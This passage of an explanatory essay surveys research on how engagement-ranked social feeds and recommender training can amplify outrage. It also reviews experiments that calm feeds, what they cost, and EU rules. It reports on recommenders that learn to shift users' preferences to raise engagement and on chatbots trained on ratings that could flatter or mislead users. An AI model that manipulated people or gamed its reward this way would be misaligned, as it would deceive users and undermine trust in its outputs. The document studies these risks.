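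minimize the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ)

Companies usually respond to changing data by retraining. They collect the cases that arose under the current model, fit a new model to them, and repeat. A stable point is a model that this process leaves unchanged because it already fits the data it produces:

θ* = the θ that minimizes the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θ*)

"Performative Prediction" uses a biased coin to show how predictions can change the outcomes being predicted, and the same arithmetic applies to a feed. Suppose readers at first react to 60% of provocative posts and 40% of calm ones. (These rates are unrealistically high to keep the sums simple.) The model predicts a rate of 50% plus *θ* for provocative posts and 50% minus *θ* for calm ones, so training sets *θ* to 0.1. Suppose also that a feed using these predictions gets people used to reacting to provocation,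 so that the true difference from 50% becomes 0.1 + 0.3*θ*. The difference rises to 0.13, and retraining sets *θ* to match. The next rounds give 0.139 and 0.142, and the process settles at 0.1 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.143.

At that stable point, the model predicts that readers will react to 64.3% of provocative posts, and they do. The company's checks would find no error, although the feed's influence on readers accounts for 4.3 percentage points of that rate. A feed is stable when its predictions are correct for the people it has influenced, so a stable feed could still be full of arguments that nobody enjoys.

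Repeated retraining doesn't always converge. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it does if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in the model has only a limited effect on the data, and that it can fail without these conditions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), which mentions recommender systems as an example, proves convergence for any method that learns continuously and whose average loss catches up with that of the best single model in hindsight. This result holds no matter how the data respond to the model.

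Feeds break the original framework's assumption that using the same model at two different times produces the same data. After X's experiment, people who had turned on the algorithm were following new accounts, so the same ranking would have produced different reactions the second time. The theory also differs from Goodhart's law, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) cautions against treating it as a repackaging of that law. In the example above, the model predicts reactions well throughout, which is separate from whether reactions are a good measure of value.

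### When training rewards changing people

In the example, the model with the smallest loss is *θ* = 0.25, not the stable point. It is badly calibrated, since it predicts a 75% reaction rate for provocative posts when the real rate is 67.5%. But it also makes readers' behaviour more predictable, which lowers the average squared error by more than the miscalibration raises it. The error is 0.225, against 0.230 at the stable point. Ordinary retraining doesn't find this model because it fits each new model to existing data. A method that took account of its own effect on readers could find it.

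A system that predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) examined when a learning algorithm picks up on the second kind of opportunity. They call the incentive to do so hidden if the algorithm learns as though it were absent.

In one test, a model had to guess two random numbers whose averages were zero, so the best guess for both was zero. By design, guessing above 0.5 for one number made the other easier to predict next time. Ordinary training did not teach the model to do this. A second version added an outer loop that trained many copies of the model side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With many copies, the models often learned to guess above 0.5, although the measure of success had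 not changed.

The researchers found a similar pattern in a simulated news site. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked the top article came back more often. With the outer loop, predictions became accurate sooner, and readers' interests changed faster and further. The extra change appeared only among models that were right more than 60% of the time. Readers' interests were bound to change somewhat in this simulation, so it can show only that the outer loop increased the change.

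Social media companies do something similar when they test several rankings on different users for a few weeks and keep the one with the best figures. If a ranking won because it made the users who saw it easier to provoke, the company would adopt it without intending that effect. This is a guess by analogy with a toy simulation. To check it, a company would have to measure users' tastes before and after such a test.

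*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared short-sighted training, which maximizes the next reaction, with training that maximizes engagement over a whole series of recommendations. The simulated users gradually adjusted their tastes to whatever they expected to see. Users with certain tastes chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes. The paper evaluated the recommenders by scoring the chosen items against users' current tastes, their original tastes, and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

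| Training | Score by current tastes | Score by original tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

In a simulation by Carroll and colleagues, training for long-term engagement earned the most engagement by drawing users to one region of taste, where they chose things they would not originally have valued. Training for short-term engagement moved them the same way, though less. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) reports a similar simulation, in which a long-term algorithm consistently learned to polarize users early so that its later recommendations would succeed more often. Carroll and colleagues designed their simulation so that changing users would increase engagement, and they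 acknowledge that real users are more complicated. They wrote that nobody had yet measured how much such manipulation happens in practice.

The formulas that X and Twitter published are short-sighted. They have no term for how the reader will behave next month, so training does not reward the model for making readers angrier in future. The feed can still have that effect, as the short-sighted recommender did. The loop among authors does not depend on such an incentive either. It only requires the ranking to keep showing posts that draw replies.

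Some platforms have moved towards long-term targets. In *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, that learns to maximize retention, that is, to keep users coming back. Kuaishou has fully launched it, and the researchers report consistent gains in retention and daily users. Pinterest researchers write in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) that many methods still put immediate engagement first, partly because it is hard to tell which recommendation caused a visit days later.

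Retention is a better proxy than session length. In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so a return visit is better evidence of value than another minute of scrolling. But training for return visits also creates an incentive to change people into users who return, so a company that switches from session length to retention has more reason to monitor how its users' tastes change.

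### Engagement as evidence of interest

Engagement is a flawed proxy, but it carries a lot of information about what people want. Agan and colleagues found that the posts Facebook ranked higher were generally ones users said they wanted more. People in the Twitter audit also wanted, on average, the posts that Twitter's ranking chose. Without a record of reactions, a platform would struggle to tell a gardener from a football fan. Reactions are also plentiful, while few people will answer a survey about every post they see.

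Other measures of what users want are imperfect too. Someone who asks for careful journalism in a survey may happily watch football instead, and the survey answer isn't obviously their true preference. For convenience, Agan and colleagues treat considered choices as preferences, but they concede that nobody can know a person's "true" preferences for certain. If a platform ranked posts by predicted survey answers, authors could learn to target those answers by writing posts that people feel they ought to approve of.

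Some kinds of engagement are probably better evidence than others of what users want to see. Agan and colleagues regard commenting as more deliberate than letting a video play, which suggests giving comments more weight. But replies on X, which take more effort than likes, were often objections. A platform therefore also needs to know whether the person wanted to see the post.

### Systems trained on approval

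Chatbots raise a similar problem, because developers train the language models behind them partly on people's ratings of their answers. Krueger and colleagues point out that any system trained on human feedback could score better by changing what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) analyses this possibility with a mathematical model in which people's standards can shift as they interact with an AI system. It compares eight definitions of what the system should aim for and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to use. The result is theoretical and doesn't measure how often real chatbots influence people in this way. A language model can also come to mislead its users more directly than a feed can. A feed's ranker can only choose among posts that people have written, so it leads to more misleading posts only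 if authors learn that such posts do well. A language model writes its own answers, so if people rate a flattering or misleading answer highly, training can immediately make similar answers more likely.

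## What weakens the loop, and what does that cost?

Several changes to a feed reduce the hostility people see, and in one experiment people's own posts also became less toxic. Some of these changes slightly reduced the time each user spent on the platform, and others did not. Researchers have mostly tested changes to the ranking, the first link in the loop, and have done much less work on the likes and other social rewards that authors receive.

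Facebook and X have changed their own ranking weights, but outsiders could not check the results. To avoid depending on the platforms, several research teams have used browser extensions, which can rearrange or hide parts of a web page before the person sees it. An extension works only on a computer, not in a phone app, and changes the feed only for the person who installs it. People who post therefore receive almost the same rewards as before, as in the feed experiments on Facebook and X.

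### Moving hostile posts down the feed

In the summer of 2024, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tried this on X (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. Such posts made up 10.6% of the average participant's feed at the start.

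Two experiments ran side by side, each with a control group whose feed stayed the same. In one, the extension pushed all the hostile posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts that fitted the participant's politics. After three days without changes and seven with them, 1,256 people completed a final survey, rating how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100.

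People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder, though either true effect could be close to zero or almost twice as large. Participants viewed about 158 posts a day, of which roughly 17 would have been hostile without the experiments. One experiment removed about 15 of these a day by moving them down the feed, while the other added only about 4. Each added post may have had more influence because it took the reader's own side, or the similar results may be partly due to chance.

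In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported feeling less angry (by 5 points out of 100) and less sad (by 3.7 points) while scrolling. A survey the day after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so the effect on mood was probably brief. That survey was too early to show whether the warmer feelings lasted.

Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. From September 2024 to February 2025, they used a browser extension to compare five new rankings, three of them from a competition among researchers, with the platforms' own rankings in the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, Reddit and X. All five raised or added posts that the team considered constructive, such as posts showing curiosity or compassion, or news from reliable outlets across the political spectrum. The team analysed 9,386 people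 who had kept the extension for at least a week.

Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 SD, so a random person with a new ranking would be less polarized than a random person without one about 50.8% of the time. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees out of 100, partly because they felt cooler towards their own side. The researchers note that this gap has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so the change would undo two and a half years of growth, though that comparison makes the effect sound larger than it would feel to the people concerned.

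Only two of the five rankings had a significant effect on polarization on their own. One added news until it made up as much as 15% of the feed (−0.044 SD). The other raised constructive posts and lowered insults, threats and moral outrage (−0.042 SD). A version that raised constructive posts without lowering hostile ones had no significant effect, which suggests that lowering hostile posts matters. But the differences between the rankings were too small for the experiment to detect reliably.

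Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because it would reach phones and give users a reason to write more constructively. That is plausible, but users could also learn to write posts that the software rates as constructive when they aren't.

### Turning down the loudest accounts

Bluesky, a social network that resembles X, lets people use feeds that outsiders have built. That allowed William Brady and his colleagues, who had earlier studied how Twitter users learn to express outrage, to write the rankings themselves. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes the experiment, which the team published in *Nature* in 2026. For eight weeks around the 2024 US election, 2,000 American Bluesky users got one of three feeds at random:

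- an engagement-based feed modelled on those of the large platforms;
- a chronological feed;
- a "diversified extremity" feed, which reduced the influence of extreme users and of people who post a great deal.

The engagement-based feed showed more moral outrage and more politics than the chronological feed. The largest increases were about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the increase in political posts after the election at 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% presumably refers to outrage. These results support the audits of Twitter and X with evidence from another platform, where the researchers knew exactly how the ranking worked because they had built it.

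The diversified feed showed less toxicity and outrage than the engagement-based one, but two sources explain this differently. Northwestern University says the researchers designed it to make toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely. Kellogg Insight says it made no judgment about content and only reduced the influence of accounts that engagement ranking tends to favour. If Kellogg Insight is right, the result is more interesting, because a platform could make its feed much calmer without deciding which posts are acceptable.

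They also disagree about how people with the engagement-based feed misjudged their network's feelings about toxic posts. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that these people underestimated how inappropriate others found such posts, while Kellogg Insight reports that they thought others were less tolerant than they really were. Brady's explanation in Kellogg Insight is that toxic posts often attract criticism, which makes readers think the network disapproves. The difference matters for the loop because the first misjudgment might lead people to write more toxic posts, while the second might lead them to hold back.

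### Ranking by values that users choose

The changes described so far rely on researchers to decide what makes a feed better. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users decide. A language model scores each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expresses each of 19 basic values, the same set that Epstein and colleagues used to examine X's feed. Users move a slider for each value between −1 (show me less) and 1 (show me more), and the system adds up the results:

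score = (weight of value 1 × its strength in the post) + (weight of value 2 × its strength in the post) + …

This ranking uses the same arithmetic as engagement-based ranking, but with the user's weights instead of the company's and scores for values instead of reactions. Suppose Tom gives caring a weight of 1 and power a weight of −0.5. A neighbour's offer of lifts to people who have lost their bus service scores 5 for caring and 0 for power, so its total is 5. A post boasting about forcing a councillor to resign scores 1 for caring and 4 for power, so its total is −1.

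In the first experiment, 141 people saw pairs of feeds built from their own X posts. One feed kept X's order and the other was ranked by a value the person held strongly. They picked out the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who moved more than one, 62%. In 188 feeds set up by people who could use all the sliders, the order of the posts had almost no relation to X's order (average correlation 0.06). These feeds gave the biggest boost to posts about the welfare of other people and of nature, whereas the strongest values in X's own feeds were pleasure and novelty.

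Recognising a feed doesn't mean being better off with it, and the experiments did not follow people through weeks of ordinary use. The system could also choose only from the 200 or so posts that X's For You feed had supplied. It might not show less outrage either, because a furious post about stranded pensioners may express caring more strongly than a polite one, and Tom's settings would then put it at the top.

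Ranking by values could also reinforce echo chambers, in which people mostly meet opinions like their own. Milli and colleagues saw signs of this when they re-ranked Twitter posts by stated preference. Values differ between political camps, so a conservative who gives more weight to tradition and public safety may see more posts by other conservatives. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also warn that a platform or a government could use the same method to force its own values on people.

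### Changing what authors get back

A platform can also change the social reward without changing the ranking. In *Changing the Incentive Structure of Social Media Platforms to Halt the Spread of Misinformation* (2023), Laura Globig, Nora Holtz and Tali Sharot added "trust" and "distrust" buttons to a simulated social network. Across six experiments with 951 people, participants shared more true posts relative to false ones when the responses they got depended on accuracy. Similarly, in the experiment by Ceylan and colleagues, points for accurate sharing changed what people shared.

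Trust buttons may curb angry posts less than false ones, because a post can be accurate and still be abusive. Participants also chose among ready-made posts, so the experiments do not show whether such buttons would change what people write. On a real platform, people might press "distrust" to punish the other side. The company would also have to decide how much weight the buttons carry in the ranking. If it counted "distrust" as engagement, pressing the button could spread the post further.

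Hiding like counts is a milder change. Instagram began testing it in 2019, and since 2021 has let users hide the counts on their own and other people's posts. Hiding counts from readers weakens what users learn from other people's posts more than what they learn from responses to their own. If Maria can't see that her neighbours' angry posts earned 250 likes each, she has less evidence that her network approves of anger. But if she can still see the likes on her own sarcastic complaints, they reward her as before. Hiding counts made little difference in the simulation by Larooij and Törnberg, but that result is inconclusive because a language model playing a user may not respond to likes as a person would.

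### Did people write differently?

What people post is the most important outcome for the loop, and the best evidence on it comes from an experiment that hid toxic posts entirely. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people in July 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements, for a study of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. A browser extension recorded what participants did for two weeks, then hid toxic text from a random half or so of them for six weeks without telling them. It hid any post, comment or reply that the software estimated at least three in ten people would call toxic. This removed 7% of what those participants would have seen, and the average toxicity score of the remaining content was 73% lower than that of the content the control group saw.

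The extension never hid what participants wrote, but the average toxicity of their own posts and comments still fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, relative to the usual level. The researchers call this contagion. Because they assigned the treatment at random, this result is stronger evidence that exposure changes what ordinary people write than the correlations in Twitter histories are.

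The result has at least two possible explanations. Participants may have come to see rudeness as less normal, which is the norm learning that Brady and colleagues describe. Or they may have quarreled less because they saw fewer insults to answer. A learned norm might last for some time after the extension stopped hiding posts, but under the second explanation the quarrels would return at once. Researchers could distinguish the two by continuing to record what participants wrote after the toxic posts came back.

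Other experiments found no such change. On Bluesky, the engagement-based feed did not significantly alter what participants posted, liked or shared, compared with the other two feeds. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference in how many posts and replies people wrote on X, though these counts do not measure tone. Stray and colleagues collected 1.2 million posts and comments by their participants, which could provide a much larger test. The team had not yet analysed the text when it announced its results in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*.

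The Bluesky result and the toxic-content result can both be right. The Bluesky experiment changed the feed, while the extension also removed hostile replies and comments, where much of the arguing happens. According to Kellogg Insight, hardly anyone in the Bluesky experiment engaged with toxic posts in the first place, so a calmer feed had little behaviour to change.

Even the positive result doesn't reflect any change in the reward for angry posts, because participants' own readers kept their usual feeds. A platform that hid toxic posts from everyone would also remove most of the reward for writing them. Writing for ProMarket, one of the researchers suggests a "multiplier" effect, in which people who see less toxicity write less of it and so expose others to less. The experiment could not measure the effect on others, because participants made up a tiny share of one another's audiences.

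### What it costs in time and advertising

The experiments disagree about whether a calmer feed drives people away.

| Change to the feed | Study | Effect on use | Effect on users' experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text hidden for six weeks | Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | Facebook: −1.3 minutes a day (9%), −27% advertisements seen. Twitter: −6% advertisements seen | Mixed results in a separate survey |
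| Five constructive rankings for up to six months | Stray and colleagues | Facebook: −0.37 minutes a day. Reddit: −0.20. X: +0.32 | Slightly worse (−0.038 SD) |
| Hostile political posts moved down for a week | Piccardi and colleagues | X: no significant change in the 2024 version of the paper, less time and fewer likes in the published one | Less anger and sadness while scrolling |
| Extreme accounts turned down for eight weeks | Northwestern University | Bluesky: no significant change in posting, liking or sharing | More enjoyment than with the engagement-based feed, after the election |

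The two versions of the X study describe the same experiment, so the difference presumably lies in the analysis. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports the published version's finding that people spent less time and gave fewer likes. ScienceBlog adds that people reacted at slightly higher rates to the posts they saw. They seem to have scrolled less without finding the remaining posts dull.

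The toxic-content experiment provides the clearest evidence of the cost. Hiding toxic text reduced a combined measure of engagement by 0.054 SD across the three platforms. On Facebook, participants saw 2.3 fewer advertisements a day, and advertisers paid about $6.72 for a thousand views at the time. That would be roughly 840 fewer views and $5.60 less revenue per person each year. For a company with ten million such users, the loss would be about $56 million a year, assuming the effect lasted and advertising prices stayed the same. The participants were heavy desktop users, so the figure for a typical user could be quite different. Advertisers might also pay more to appear in a less toxic feed, though Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think anecdotal evidence suggests this effect is small.

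Participants also spent 1.8 minutes more per day on 38 other websites where the extension hid nothing, mainly other social media such as Reddit. If only one platform cleans up its feed, it may therefore lose some of its users' time to competitors, while the benefits of calmer conversation spread to people who bring it no revenue. If all the large platforms did so together, users would have fewer alternatives and each company would probably lose less. That supports a common rule, although the experiment did not test one.

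Less use does not mean users are worse off. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues showed some participants more toxic posts than others. Those who saw more were 18% more likely to open the comments, apparently out of curiosity. Participants also said how much money they would want for reading similar posts in future. There were signs that they wanted more money to read a hateful post than a similar neutral one, which suggests that they disliked it. Swearing without hatred made no significant difference to the amount, and people found it more entertaining. A company that judged posts only by clicks would count hateful and merely profane posts as equally successful.

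The Prosocial Ranking Challenge offers more hope that platforms can weaken the loop without losing users' time, at least on X, where people spent more time with the new rankings. The researchers say they don't know why. X's ranking may never have been tuned to maximize time. The formula Twitter published in 2023 gave more weight to the chance that a reader would reply to a post than to the chance that they would stay in its conversation for at least two minutes, so a different order could hold people for longer. Stray and colleagues conclude that a platform's existing ranking isn't necessarily the best one even for its own business. Their participants reported slightly worse experiences on average, mainly with the ranking that added news and the one that showed posts challenging stereotypes about the parties. The ranking that lowered insults and outrage reduced polarization without a significant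 loss in reported experience.

Brady told Kellogg Insight that the trade-off between divisive content and a platform's success "may be overstated". His evidence is that Bluesky users enjoyed the diversified feed more, and enjoyment may well bring people back over the years. But advertisers pay for views, and eight weeks is too short to find out whether happier users eventually make up for the time they no longer spend there. Some of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are building open-source ranking tools for Bluesky and related apps instead of waiting for the large platforms.

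### The European right to a feed without profiling

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed without profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict what someone will like. Users can therefore leave the personalized ranking, but platforms don't have to change it for everyone and can keep it as the default.

A feed without profiling can still rank by engagement. A list of the posts with the most replies in the country, the same for every reader, would use nobody's personal history but could be full of arguments. TikTok announced in 2023 that its European users could replace personalized videos with ones popular locally and worldwide. A chronological feed also satisfies the rule, but on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 it substantially reduced the time people spent there, so companies have little reason to promote it.

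The option also has to be easy to keep. In October 2025, in a case brought by the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to let people in the Netherlands choose a feed without profiling on Facebook and Instagram and to stop the apps from undoing that choice.

The rule can weaken the rewards for angry posts only if many people use the option. In the X experiment of 2023, 24% of the American participants were already using the chronological feed, which gives a rough idea of how many might. Suppose again that Maria's readers would give an angry post 40 likes if they all had the ranked feed and 20 if none of them did. With 24% of them on a chronological feed, she would get about 35 likes, which would only slightly reduce her reason to write another angry post.
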